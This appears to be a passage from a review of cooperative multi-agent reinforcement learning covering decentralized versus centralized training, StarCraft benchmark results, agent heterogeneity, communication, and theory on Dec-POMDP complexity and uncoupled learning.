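MAPPO, the best-known centralized variant of this method, changes only the critic. During training, the critic receives the full state of the environment or all the agents' observations, while each actor still receives only its own agent's observations. QMIX, another centralized method, learns a value for each agent's actions and uses the full state to combine these into a value for the team. Both methods need a simulator or laboratory where someone can collect every agent's data.

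Parameter sharing is less obvious. A single network controls every agent, so they all have the same learning rule, settings and update times. Designers often add an index to each agent's observations so that the network can treat agent 1 differently from agent 2, but then someone must assign the indices. If agents have different numbers of actions, the designer must also pad the shorter action lists.

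| Arrangement | What the critic sees in training | Prior agreement, apart from any common reward |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, local critics | The agent's own observations | None required, though experimenters usually give all agents the same rule and settings |
| One network for all agents, local critics | Each agent's own observations | The parameters, learning rule and update times, and often a numbering of the agents |
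| Local actors, central critic | The full state or everyone's observations | A common critic and a place to collect everyone's data |
| Agents that exchange messages | The agent's own and its neighbors' observations | A channel and a message format |

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) count parameter sharing as centralized training, as Amato does. But in *MATES*, Abboud and Gal (2026) describe their training as decentralized even though their agents share parameters. *Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Agent Teams* (2025) calls a method "fully decentralized" even though its agents communicate.

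Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' version of independent PPO belongs in the second row of the table. All the agents use the same actor parameters and the same critic parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that training is centralized in this one respect.

### From early instability to StarCraft

In the first neural independent learners, each agent had its own Q-learning network. *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making* (2025) reports that a version with memory, independent DRQN, could become unstable because its agents were not synchronized when they relearned from stored episodes. Shared random seeds are meant to solve this problem. Other researchers built hysteretic and lenient updates into such networks, or used actor-critic methods such as PPO.

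Progress was hard to compare until researchers settled on common tests. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) provides one, a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit and acts on what that unit can observe locally. Some teams combine short-range fighters, long-range fighters and healers, so their members differ in capability.

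*Independent Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (2019) used StarCraft battles to test independent learners that imitate their own best past games. Over five trials, they won more often than both ordinary independent actor-critic learners and COMA, a centrally trained method. Like optimistic learning, self-imitation gives more weight to good outcomes. If all agents receive the same reward and pick their best games in the same way, they will imitate the same games without exchanging any information.

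Independent PPO needed no such addition. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested it on 16 maps against the hardest built-in opponent and compared some of the results with those MAPPO's developers had reported. The table shows median win rates (%) after 10 million steps.

| Battle | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 80 | 0 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 60 | 9 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 stalkers and 6 zealots | 90 | 80 |
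| 3 marines against 3 marines | 100 | 100 |
| 2 marines against 1 zealot | 100 | 100 |

Independent PPO also beat QMIX on the three harder maps. It did substantially worse on several hard maps when the experimenters gave its critic the full state. They suggest that the extra information may be irrelevant to the learning problem or make it larger. Tan's short-sighted hunters similarly learned more slowly when they received a partner's sightings.

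The method performed poorly without clipping on all six maps where the experimenters removed it. Lowering the learning rate instead did not restore performance, so clipping must do more than slow learning down. It may prevent the occasional very large update that a change in a partner's behavior would otherwise cause.

These results show that a team can learn to win without a critic that has full information. Every agent used the same networks, though, so the results don't show how separate learners would do. The experimenters also adjusted some settings from map to map.

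The battles also did not test the hardest coordination problem. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that at least some of the StarCraft maps lack the obstacles found in small matrix games, possibly because units can coordinate one after another instead of all at once. In a separate test, they found that independent PPO is still prone to settling on a safe but inferior combination of actions.

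*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) confirms that neural networks do not remove this problem in the climbing game. Agents played 25 rounds at a time, so a perfect team would earn 275. A single learner that chose both agents' actions consistently reached 275. Agents with separate actors and a central critic often settled on the equilibrium worth 7 per round and earned 175. In a third method, both actors had all the information but still chose their actions independently. This team always settled on 7, so information alone was evidently not enough to make the agents switch together.

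### Fully decentralized training in 2025 and 2026

On a later version of the StarCraft benchmark, with 20 units on each side, centralized training did better than fully decentralized training. *GTDE* (2025) introduced a compromise in which agents share information within groups during training. Over 200 test rounds per model, the grouped method improved on centralized training by 6.0% and on fully decentralized training by 17.0%.

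In a task with 64 agents, however, independent actor-critic learners did better than a centralized method with networks of the same size. Each agent observes 877 numbers, so a critic that sees every agent's observations has to handle more than 56,000. Giving the critic all this information can therefore hinder learning in large teams, which need coordination most.

Bhustali and colleagues measured the loss against a much stricter standard than the performance of another learning method. Their four agents each maintain one deteriorating component of a system. At every step, an agent can inspect its component, repair it or do nothing. The components differ in how fast they wear out, how accurately an inspection reveals their condition (80% to 90%) and how much a repair costs (30 to 90). The agents share these costs and a penalty if the whole system fails.

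The system is small enough for a planner with access to all observations to compute a nearly optimal policy. If that policy costs C* and the agents' policies cost C, the "price of decentralization" is

(C − C*) / C* × 100%

The average loss was only 0.3% when the system needed all four components to work, but 10.3% when it needed just one. If every component is essential, each agent should maintain its own, whatever the others do. If one is enough, the best plan is to maintain the two components that are cheapest to repair and let the other two fail, so an agent's best action depends on whether another agent is keeping the system running.

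Separate agents can learn to divide labor. In one of the better runs, agents 1 and 2 repaired their components in staggered five-step cycles, while agents 3 and 4 did nothing. No agent could see a clock, but each tracked the probable condition of its component. This estimate fell predictably after each repair, so the agent could use it as a timer. The two timers were out of phase because of what the agents had learned in training.

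Independent learning accounts for only part of the 10.3% loss. Some of the methods in the average used a central critic, and imperfect learning also contributed, since a centralized learner in the same task sometimes settled on maintaining only one component. The agents also received help that the figure doesn't reflect. They shared parameters even in the versions listed as decentralized. The researchers also evaluated each run at 11 points, with 100,000 simulated trials at each, and kept the best policy, but a team in the field would have nobody to do this for it.

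Abboud and Gal reduced what the agents have to learn together. They first trained one agent alone, for instance to find its way through a map, then froze its network and copied it to every member of the team. Team training adjusted only a small adapter network, which alters the frozen network's input to take account of nearby agents. This meant adjusting 3.5% to 7.3% as many parameters as full training, and the teams consistently did better than teams trained from scratch. The method is promising for robots from different makers because each agent's initial skill is learned without partners, but in these experiments all the robots were identical and had the same frozen network and adapter.

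### Defining and measuring capability differences

Experimenters long described teams as "heterogeneous" without saying exactly what differed. *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) distinguishes physical differences, such as those in sensors or motors, from behavioral ones. Two physically identical drones differ in behavior if one surveys a site from a distance while the other inspects it up close.

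Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give mathematical definitions of five types of difference, each tied to a function in the model of the game:

- Observation: the agents would sense the same state differently, as with a camera and a contact sensor.
- Response transition: the same events change the agents' own states differently. A collision might stop a light robot but hardly slow a heavy one.
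- Effect transition: the agents' actions change the rest of the world differently, as when two robots push at full power and one moves the block farther.
- Objective: the agents have different reward functions.
- Policy: the agents would act differently on the same observation.

The first three items on the list cover most capability differences. Like the definition of a Dec-POMDP, the list leaves out computing power and the learning rule. A policy describes what an agent currently does, and two agents with the same learning rule can develop different policies because they have had different experiences.

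Any discrepancy at all makes two agents different under these definitions, so Hu and colleagues also measure its size. For a function F, such as the one that determines how an agent's actions move the block, the distance between agents i and j is

d(i, j) = ∫ D[ Fᵢ(·|x) ‖ Fⱼ(·|x) ] p(x) dx

Here x is a situation, p(x) is how often it arises, and D measures how far apart the two agents' outcomes are in that situation. If a strong and a weak robot are pushing a block and their outcomes differ only when it is on a slope, which happens 5% of the time, that difference has a weight of 5%.

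In practice, the researchers estimate the distance between agents from training records, using a neural network that learns to represent each agent's outcomes in a standard form. In a test with two groups of two agents, the distances were much smaller within groups than between them, and they grew as the researchers added more kinds of difference. The researchers then use the distances to decide which agents should share a network. But the calculation needs records from every agent, so an independent learner couldn't use it to learn how it differs from its partner.

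Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, ask instead whether two agents are interchangeable. Consider an exchange g that swaps agents and relabels their actions, observations and states where necessary. If E(π) lists the values that a combination of policies π brings in every situation, the exchange is a symmetry when

E(g·π) = g·E(π) for every π

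Two agents have the same structural type if some symmetry puts one in the other's place.

In the game at the pillar, the strong and the weak robot have the same type, because exchanging them leaves every reward unchanged. In the climbing game, the agents have different types, even though they have the same actions and rewards and observe nothing. The rewards 11, 7 and 5 each appear in only one cell, so an exchange that preserved them would have to match a with a, b with b and c with c. But the reward is 6 when the row agent plays b and the column agent plays c, and 0 when they do the reverse. Wang and Lawry prove more generally that a common reward does not make agents structurally alike.

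Their definition requires agents to randomize independently. If agents agreed beforehand to use a common random draw, such as one from a shared seed, they could produce combinations of behavior that independent draws cannot, and this could change which agents count as the same type.

### One network for two different bodies

Bettini and colleagues built a task in which identical policies are bound to fail. A rigid bar connects a large robot and a small one, and they must pass through a wall with a large gap and a small gap. Each robot knows its velocity, its position relative to each gap, and its distance and direction from the goal. It cannot work out its own size from this information, and because the robots start in random order, it cannot work it out from its starting position either.

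A shared network gives the same command to any robots with the same observations. It cannot send the large robot to the large gap because the observations don't show which robot is large. In four training runs, teams with a shared network never got through the wall. Teams in which each robot had its own network learned to send each robot through the gap that fitted it.

Sometimes a robot's own observations do reveal its role. In another task, two robots of unequal mass move along a line. The team earns more when its fastest member goes faster and loses reward for the energy it uses, so the heavy robot should stay still while the light one moves. Both robots start at rest, and the network they share makes both push. The light robot accelerates faster, and the network can then treat the faster robot as the light one. In this experiment the robots sent each other their velocities, but a robot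 might need only its own speed if the network had learned how fast each kind accelerates.

Roles inferred in this way are fragile. When the researchers added random errors to the velocity readings, the shared network sometimes misidentified the robots and set the heavy one moving. Separate networks were unaffected because the heavy robot's network had learned not to push. In another task, two robots carried an unevenly weighted bar through a single gap. With moderate sensor noise during training, teams with separate networks succeeded more than 80% of the time, and teams with a shared network less than 40%.

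The same weakness appeared on real robots. Two identical robots had to pass each other in a corridor wide enough for one, with recesses in the middle where one could wait. In simulation, separate networks learned this in 20 rounds of training and a shared network took about 300, but after training both completed every run within 15 seconds. On the real robots, errors in the velocity readings made the pair with the shared network keep swapping roles near the recesses, and they finished only five of ten runs within a minute. The pair with separate networks did as well as in simulation.

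Robots with separate networks still depend on a convention formed during training. Because the two robots trained together, one learned to give way and the other to go first. If two robots that had both learned to go first met, neither would give way. The convention is stored in the robots' parameters, where it is harder to notice than a written rule.

Llanes, Jensen and Coogan (2026), in *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, also used separate actors for robots with different bodies. Their drone learned to land on a wheeled rover while the rover learned to help. In hardware tests, every landing succeeded when each actor worked through a controller with a physical model of its vehicle, compared with 60% of landings when the actors were ordinary networks. The robots acted separately but had trained with a central critic.

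### What messages add

In Bettini and colleagues' experiments, neighboring robots send each other what they observe. During training, HetGPPO, their method with separate networks, also passes corrections back through the messages, so each network learns to send information that helps its neighbors. These agents are not independent learners, but comparing them with agents that can't communicate gives an idea of how much the ban on communication reduces performance.

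*Enhancing Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Cooperation in Decentralized MARL via GNN-driven Intrinsic Rewards* (Monon, Barua and Khan, 2025) describes simulations with infrequent rewards and agents that differ in features such as size, speed and range of sight. It introduces CoHet, which adds a second reward to the training method HetGPPO. Each agent learns a model of how observations change after an action. When an agent moves, its neighbors use their models to predict what it will observe next, and it loses reward in proportion to their errors. Closer neighbors count for more, so if one neighbor is at a distance of 1 and another at 3, their predictions have weights of 75% and 25%.

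The penalty encourages predictable behavior and gives agents feedback between the rare task rewards. In a second version, each agent uses only its own predictions. The table shows average rewards after 200,000 steps (higher is better).

| Task | Independent PPO | HetGPPO | CoHet, neighbors' predictions | CoHet, own predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flocking around a landmark | −0.73 | −0.49 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
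| Going to individual landmarks | 2.93 | 0.75 | 1.97 | 1.80 |
| Pushing a heavy package | 7.92 | 0.96 | 5.27 | 5.13 |
| Collecting rewards spread over an area | 26.13 | 17.81 | 34.86 | 31.75 |
| Spreading out over landmarks | −529 | −701 | −478 | −390 |
| Moving a linked pair through a gap | −112.5 | −55.1 | −2.7 | −9.1 |

Both versions of CoHet beat independent PPO in four of the six tasks. But independent PPO beat HetGPPO in four of the six, even though HetGPPO's agents could communicate. Messages give an agent more inputs to learn to interpret, so HetGPPO might have caught up if training had lasted longer than 200,000 steps.

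The comparison with CoHet doesn't isolate the effect of communication either, because CoHet also has the extra reward. Agents that used only their own predictions got most of the improvement, and in one task they did better than agents that used their neighbors' predictions. Agents that exchange nothing may therefore be able to get part of CoHet's advantage. Adding the self-prediction reward to independent PPO would test this, but Monon and colleagues don't report that experiment.

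The results on these tasks fit the pattern from the earlier hunting and pushing simulations. Independent PPO did best when agents had their own landmarks to reach, which requires little coordination, and when they pushed a package, where one agent can make up for another's error. It did worst, relative to CoHet, when a linked pair had to go through a gap together at the right angle.

In *Learning to Cooperate using Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent System*, Khan and Gini varied the size of the environment instead. Two robots on a grid had to find a load, lift it together and carry it to a goal. If they moved in different directions, they dropped it. Each robot received its own position and those of the load and the goal, but no information about its partner.

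The robots learned the task in 100,000 training steps on a 4-by-3 grid and in 200,000 on a 5-by-5 grid. On an 8-by-6 grid, they still failed after a million steps. When they could send each other their positions, they learned the task on the largest grid in about a million steps. On the 5-by-5 grid, these messages made learning considerably slower, probably because the network had more inputs.

A larger grid makes accidental success much rarer. Two robots that choose at random among five actions (four directions and a lift) move in the same direction 16% of the time. The chance of doing so five times in a row is about one in 10,000, and lower still if they must also head toward the goal. Messages let a robot learn what to do when its partner is in position, instead of averaging over all the times when its partner is elsewhere.

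Khan and Gini do not consider their evidence conclusive. They tried only three grid sizes, used small networks and trained them for at most a million steps. In a further experiment, eight robots had to move four loads on the large 8 by 6 grid. One pair consistently failed to cooperate, even though the robots could see the whole grid.

### Teammates with unequal computing power

An agent's size, speed and sensors affect what it can do or see, while its computing power affects how far ahead it can plan. Its partners may not notice that limit until a plan goes wrong. *Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Jin, Hong and colleagues, 2023) models differences in computing power with capability types, ranked from weakest to strongest. A type might be the number of moves an agent can search ahead. A stronger agent can simulate a weaker one, but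 not the reverse. Each agent knows only its own type.

In one example, two players take turns moving a single figure on a board. A band of fire separates the figure from a field of coins. Each move that ends in the fire subtracts 2 points, and each coin adds 100. The game lasts 20 turns. An expert can look 20 moves ahead and a novice only two.

| Team | Reward |
|---|---|
| Two experts | 1,490 |
| Two novices | 0 |
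| Expert that ignores the difference, with a novice | −20 |
| Expert that infers the novice's type, with a novice | −2 |

Two experts cross the fire in five moves and collect 15 coins. Two novices can't see as far as the coins, so they stay out of the fire. In the mixed team, the expert steps into the fire, expecting its partner to keep going, but the novice sees only fire ahead and steps back. They repeat this ten times and lose 20 points, so replacing a novice with an expert has made the team do worse. Multiplying all the rewards by the same factor would multiply the loss too, so there is no limit to how much such a team can lose.

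The capability-aware expert enters the fire only once. At first, it treats its partner as equally likely to have any capability up to the expert's own. After each of the partner's moves, it multiplies its belief in each capability by the probability that a player with that capability would have made the move. Another expert would have continued through the fire, so when the novice steps back, the expert stops expecting to cross.

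In another example, an expert and a novice meet in a narrow tunnel. The expert tries to pass first to reach valuable coins beyond the novice's horizon, while the novice tries to reach less valuable ones. An expert that ignores the difference in capability does not yield, and the team earns nothing. A capability-aware expert yields after one turn of deadlock, and the team earns 4 points, as many as two novices earn.

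The benefit was much smaller in checkers. Jin and colleagues paired players that searched two, four, six or eight moves ahead, with teammates alternating moves. They set teams with a capability-aware expert against otherwise identical teams whose expert ignored the difference in capability. Over 960 games, the capability-aware teams' wins exceeded their losses by 3.3% of all games. If few games were drawn, chance would typically shift that figure by about three percentage points, so this is weak evidence of an advantage.

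A second test gives somewhat stronger support. Against a single opponent as weak as the team's novice, capability-aware teams had a net score of 26.0% over 600 games, compared with 12.8% for teams that ignored the difference. Against an opponent as strong as the expert, capability-aware teams did slightly worse than the other teams, at −21.2% compared with −17.7%. Jin and colleagues attribute this to wrong guesses early in the game, before the expert had seen enough moves.

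These players share knowledge of the rules, the list of possible types and how a player of each weaker type would plan. They also see the whole board and every move their teammate makes, and the expert could not infer anything about its teammate's type without this information. An independent learner has no record of its partner's moves to reason from, but it also would not start by assuming that its partner plans as it does. It would estimate the value of stepping into the fire from the results of its earlier attempts, which never led to coins with this novice. It would probably need many attempts to learn what the capability-aware expert inferred from one move.

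## Theory: what hidden information costs even the best team

The teams described so far failed because they learned badly or misjudged a teammate. Suppose instead that the agents know the game perfectly, including each other's sensors and strengths, and agree on a joint policy before play starts. During play, each agent still sees only its own situation. Independent learners in the same game can't earn more than the best such policy does, because learning can't give an agent information that its sensors never receive.

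### Two rescuers and two doors

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a one-step game in which two rescuers look for a victim who is equally likely to be behind the left or right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal that points to the correct door 80% of the time, then chooses a door to enter. They receive 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the empty one, and a penalty p < 0 if they split up.

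If both follow their signals, they are both right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong 4% of the time, and they split up in the remaining 32%. Their expected reward is

0.64 × 10 + 0.04 × (−10) + 0.32p = 6 + 0.32p

They could also ignore the signals and always enter the left door, which would be right half the time and earn 0 on average. With a penalty of −2, following the signals earns 5.36 and is the best the pair can do. With a penalty of −20, following them earns −0.4, so the pair should ignore them. The two policies earn the same when the penalty is −18.75.

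A planner that saw both signals would score 6 whatever the penalty, because it would always send the rescuers to the same door. Hidden information therefore lowers the team's score by 0.64 points when the penalty is −2 and by all 6 points when it is −20. Bhustali and colleagues measured their "price of decentralization" against a planner of this kind, so separate agents may have been unable to avoid some of the measured loss, however well they learned.

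Rescuers who ignore their signals average 0 only if they have agreed on a door. If each tossed a coin, they would split up half the time and average −10 with the larger penalty of −20. Garrido-Merchán points out that a learner that always enters the left door is behaving correctly under that penalty, even though it may look as if it has failed to use its sensor.

He also concludes that the penalty for splitting up, rather than the quality of the information, decides whether the signals are worth using. That goes too far, since he compares penalties at only one level of accuracy. If both signals were right 90% of the time, the team would earn 8 + 0.18p by following them, which is still 4.4 when the penalty p is −20.

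Unequal sensors make the problem worse. The table compares a pair with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 to two evenly matched pairs, one of which has the same average accuracy.

| Accuracy of the two signals | Both right | Both wrong | Split up | Reward for following | Penalty at which following earns 0 | Planner that sees both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 64% | 4% | 32% | 6 + 0.32p | −18.75 | 6 |
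| 0.75 and 0.75 | 56.25% | 6.25% | 37.5% | 5 + 0.375p | −13.3 | 5 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 54% | 4% | 42% | 5 + 0.42p | −11.9 | 8 |

The planner does best with the unequal pair, because it can send both rescuers wherever the better sensor indicates. Separate rescuers can't do this, even if both know whose sensor is better, because the one with the poor sensor doesn't know the better sensor's reading. With a penalty of −2, the unequal pair loses 3.84 points because of hidden information, compared with 0.75 for the equal pair with the same average accuracy.

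### Policies that no single member can improve

Suppose both signals are 80% accurate, the penalty for splitting up is −10, and both rescuers always enter the left door. They earn 0 on average, but would earn 2.8 if both followed their signals. If only one starts to follow its signal, they are both right 40% of the time, both wrong 10% and split up 50%, which earns −2, so neither has a reason to change alone. With a penalty of −20, always entering the left door is the better policy, but two rescuers that follow their signals have no reason to change alone either. They earn −0.4 on average, and would earn −7 if only one of them switched to always entering the left door.

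In the 1950s and 1960s, the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied people who share a goal but have different information, a subject they called team theory. A joint policy is "person-by-person optimal" if no member can improve it alone. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a common-payoff game, as Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026) note in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*. The best joint policy is always an equilibrium because all members share the same reward, so none can gain by deviating from it alone. But an equilibrium may not be the best policy, and Garrido-Merchán shows that the gap between the two can be arbitrarily large.

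Radner found conditions under which the gap disappears. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2014) summarizes his 1962 result, which covers a class of static teams, where each member's information depends only on random events outside the team and not on what other members do. If the team's cost is also a smooth, strictly convex function of the members' actions, the only person-by-person optimal policy is the best joint policy. Such a cost is shaped like a bowl. If no member can lower it alone, the surface is level in every member's direction, which happens only at the bottom of the bowl.

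The rescuers form a static team, but their rewards do not have this shape. When the penalty is −10, the pair earns 2.8 if both follow, 0 if both go left, and −2 if one follows and the other goes left. If they switch one at a time from both going left to both following, they must pass through a policy that is worse than both.

### Actions that work as signals

In a static team with normally distributed information and quadratic costs, linear policies are optimal, meaning that each member multiplies what it sees by a constant. Witsenhausen's counterexample of 1968 showed that nonlinear policies can do better when one member's action changes what another observes, even if the cost is still quadratic. A first controller sees a normally distributed random number exactly and may shift it, at a cost of k² times the square of the shift. A second controller sees the shifted number through random noise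 and tries to cancel it, and the square of whatever is left is added to the team's cost. In the classic case, the standard deviation is 5 for the number and 1 for the noise, and k is 0.2. The best linear policies cost about 0.96. If the first controller instead moves every positive number to 5 and every negative one to −5, the second can almost always tell which it was, and the cost falls to about 0.40. Mitter and Sahai later showed that nonlinear policies can beat the best linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor. In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) prove that linear policies are always optimal if the standard deviation of the number is at most half that of the noise, and otherwise are optimal exactly when k is large enough.

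Agents that can't send messages can therefore still communicate if one can observe some effect of another's actions. But they need a code, so the second controller has to know in advance that the first will move the number to 5 or −5. Agents can also coordinate through something that neither controls. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives the example of two robots that can both observe the weather and agree beforehand to meet at one place if the sun is shining and at another if it isn't.

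### How hard it is to find the best joint policy

Each rescuer has only four rules to choose from: follow the signal, do the opposite, always go left or always go right, so all 16 pairs are easy to check. In a longer game, a policy must specify an action for every sequence of observations the agent might receive. With two possible observations and two actions at each step, three decisions involve 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 sequences, which gives one agent 2¹⁴ = 16,384 policies. Ten decisions involve 2,046 sequences, and the number of policies has 616 digits.

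An agent working alone can replace its history with a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the world. In a team, the agent must also predict what its partner will do, which depends on observations only the partner has seen. Each agent would therefore also need a belief about the other's history. Garrido-Merchán identifies this as the reason planning for a team is so much harder than planning for a single agent.

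Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that deciding whether any joint policy for a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP earns at least a given reward is NEXP-complete, even with only two agents. The result applies to horizons shorter than the number of states and assumes that the planner knows the whole game in advance. NEXP, or nondeterministic exponential time, is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer given a correct solution could verify it in exponential time. A NEXP-complete problem is as hard as any in the class.

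No algorithm can solve every such problem in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. This has been proven, unlike the conjecture that P and NP differ. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a problem of size n. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve it in every case. Sinha and colleagues note that finding approximate solutions is hard too.

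Bernstein and colleagues proved this by turning a tiling puzzle, already known to be NEXP-complete, into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether given types of tile can cover a square floor of a given width without breaking rules about which types may lie next to each other. In the game, each of two agents learns one randomly chosen position on the floor, one binary digit at a time, and then names a tile for it. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same position, if their tiles break the rules for neighboring positions, or if either names the wrong tile for the top left corner.

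Since neither agent knows the other's position, they can be sure of losing nothing only if they have agreed before play on a valid tiling of the entire floor. For a floor 1,024 tiles wide, the game takes about 40 steps, but the agreement must cover more than a million positions. Working out the agreement is the hard part, since carrying it out takes each agent a single action.

### Agents whose states evolve independently

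Planning becomes easier if the agents do not affect each other's states or observations. Goldman and Zilberstein consider teams in which each agent's state changes only through its own actions, its observations depend only on its own state and actions, and all the agents' observations together determine the full state of the system. They prove that each agent then knows its own state exactly, although it may know nothing about the others'. The agents still share a reward, which can depend on all their states.

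An example is a pair of robots that must meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each knows its own position but can't see the other, and its moves sometimes fail. A robot can't infer anything about its partner's position from its own past route, so its best policy depends only on its current position and the time. In a problem like this, an agent with two possible states and two actions needs only 20 entries to specify ten decisions, one for each state at each step. It has 2²⁰ policies, or about a million, compared with a 616-digit number in the general case.

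The planning problem for such teams is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed joint policy quickly, but no known algorithm solves the worst case in polynomial time. If there is a single meeting place and every move carries the same penalty, each robot can plan its own quickest route in polynomial time. The same is true with several meeting places if a robot never gains by changing its destination on the way. For the wider class of problems with independent states, *A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning* (2014) reports an algorithm that is several orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones.

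Small changes to the task can destroy this independence. If both robots can push the same obstacle, one robot's movement may depend on what the other does. One robot's flashlight may change what the other can see. The block pushers never had this independence, because both move the block. Goldman and Zilberstein leave open whether the problem is also easier when the agents' states evolve independently but their combined observations don't reveal the full state. Their results are also about planning, so they don't guarantee that agents can learn such a task from experience.

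### Hard cases and typical tasks

NEXP-completeness means that some Dec-POMDPs, such as those that encode tiling puzzles, are extremely hard. We can't infer from it how often such cases arise in practice. When agents push a block and the right push depends mainly on where the block is now, they don't need to agree on what to do after each of a million different histories.

Sinha and colleagues tested this on standard benchmarks. Their planner improves one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the task, but the equilibrium it reaches may not be the best one. In their example, two agents get a reward of 2 if both play a, 6 if both play b, and −10 if they mismatch. If the partner plays a 90% of the time, the average reward is 0.8 for playing a and −8.4 for playing b, so the planner converges to the equilibrium with a reward of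 2.

Their remedy resembles the optimism of Lauer and Riedmiller's learners. At first the planner scores an action by (1/λ) log E[e^(λX)], where X is the reward and E denotes the average, which gives high rewards extra weight. With λ = 1, action a scores 1.9 and b scores 3.7, so the planner chooses b and later finds the equilibrium worth 6. It then lowers λ to zero, which restores the ordinary average.

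In the benchmark tests, each agent knew the current step number and had only a few memory states to summarize its past. With one memory state, it could react only to its latest observation and the step number. The table gives total rewards over 50 steps, using the best of five starting points for each result. The last column gives the better result from two planners that let agents remember more of their history.

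| Task | 1 memory state | 2 memory states | 3 memory states | Planners with longer histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a door from noisy evidence | −80.9 | 54.1 | 71.6 | 81.0 |
| Pushing boxes, some of which need two agents | 1,113 | 1,192 | 1,200 | 1,210 |
| Visiting sites with Mars rovers | 126.4 | 126.3 | 127.2 | 129.0 |

The last two tasks are much larger than the first, but agents with no memory came within 8% and 2% of the best result. Sinha and colleagues conclude that these tasks "are not as hard as one might think" and that the field needs harder benchmarks. The door task is small but requires memory, because the agents have to accumulate evidence before they act. Without the optimistic stage, the reward for box pushing with two memory states fell from 1,192 to 435.

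These scores are close to those of other planners, but that doesn't show they are close to the best possible. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) gives a method for calculating an upper limit on what any joint policy could earn, by assuming that the agents learn the true state at regular intervals, which can only help them.

Planners can handle much larger problems if chance affects only the starting state. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2025) introduces tasks of this kind that can have millions of states and thousands of observations per agent. The paper's planner also improves one agent at a time and guarantees only an equilibrium, so a team that follows its plan could still end up like the rescuers who always enter the left door.

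## Theory: learning from nothing but one's own payoffs

Independent learners have no planner that knows the whole game and can give them a joint policy before play, and they may not know the game at all themselves. Game theorists have asked what a learning rule can guarantee in all or nearly all games when each agent knows only its own actions and payoffs. The agents' payoffs may also differ, so the outcome with the highest welfare (the sum of all agents' payoffs) may not be one that every agent would choose.

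*Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) gives the example of a wind farm. The power one turbine produces depends on how much the others take from the wind. A turbine can't observe how the others are set, and engineers understand the airflow between turbines too poorly to calculate the best combination of settings.

### What a learning rule may use

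A learning rule is uncoupled if an agent's behavior may depend on its own payoff function and on everyone's actions, but not on the others' payoff functions. It is completely uncoupled if it uses only the agent's own past actions and payoffs:

pᵢ(t) = Fᵢ( aᵢ(1), uᵢ(1), …, aᵢ(t−1), uᵢ(t−1) )

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are agent i's action and payoff in each earlier round, and pᵢ(t) gives the probability of each of its actions in round t. In a game with one state, an independent Q-learner follows a completely uncoupled rule, while a joint-action learner follows an uncoupled one.

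Without a restriction like this, convergence is trivial, because each agent could work out the game's equilibrium from everyone's payoffs and move toward it. A common reward removes part of the restriction, because an agent that knows its own payoff function and that the reward is common also knows everyone else's payoffs.

### Why uncoupled rules can miss an equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied agents that adjust their probabilities continuously and without randomness:

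dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ)

The vector x contains every agent's current probabilities, which all the agents can see, and uᵢ is now agent i's whole payoff function. The functions Fᵢ must be smooth, and convergence must be robust, meaning that small displacements from the equilibrium die out exponentially. By the theorem, there are games with a single Nash equilibrium for which every such rule fails to converge to equilibrium, either in the game itself or in some game with nearly the same payoffs. The proof does not depend on whether the agents are rational.

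One of their examples has three agents with two actions each, L and R. Agent 1 earns 1 if its action differs from agent 2's and 0 otherwise. Likewise, agent 2 earns 1 if its action differs from agent 3's, and agent 3 earns 1 if its action differs from agent 1's. In the only equilibrium, each agent chooses L with probability 0.5.

If agent 3's payoff for playing L against agent 1's R rises from 1 to about 1.08, the equilibrium moves to a point where agent 1 plays L with probability 0.52 and the others still play it with probability 0.5. A rule that converges in this second game must keep agent 1 at 0.52 once play reaches that point. But agent 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also keep it at 0.52 at the same point in the original game, where it should return to 0.5.

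The same argument applies to each agent and to any small displacement, so no agent's own displacement pulls it back toward 0.5. Every diagonal entry is therefore zero in the matrix of derivatives that describes motion near the equilibrium. The matrix's eigenvalues have the same sum as its diagonal entries, which is zero, so they cannot all have the negative real parts that stability would require.

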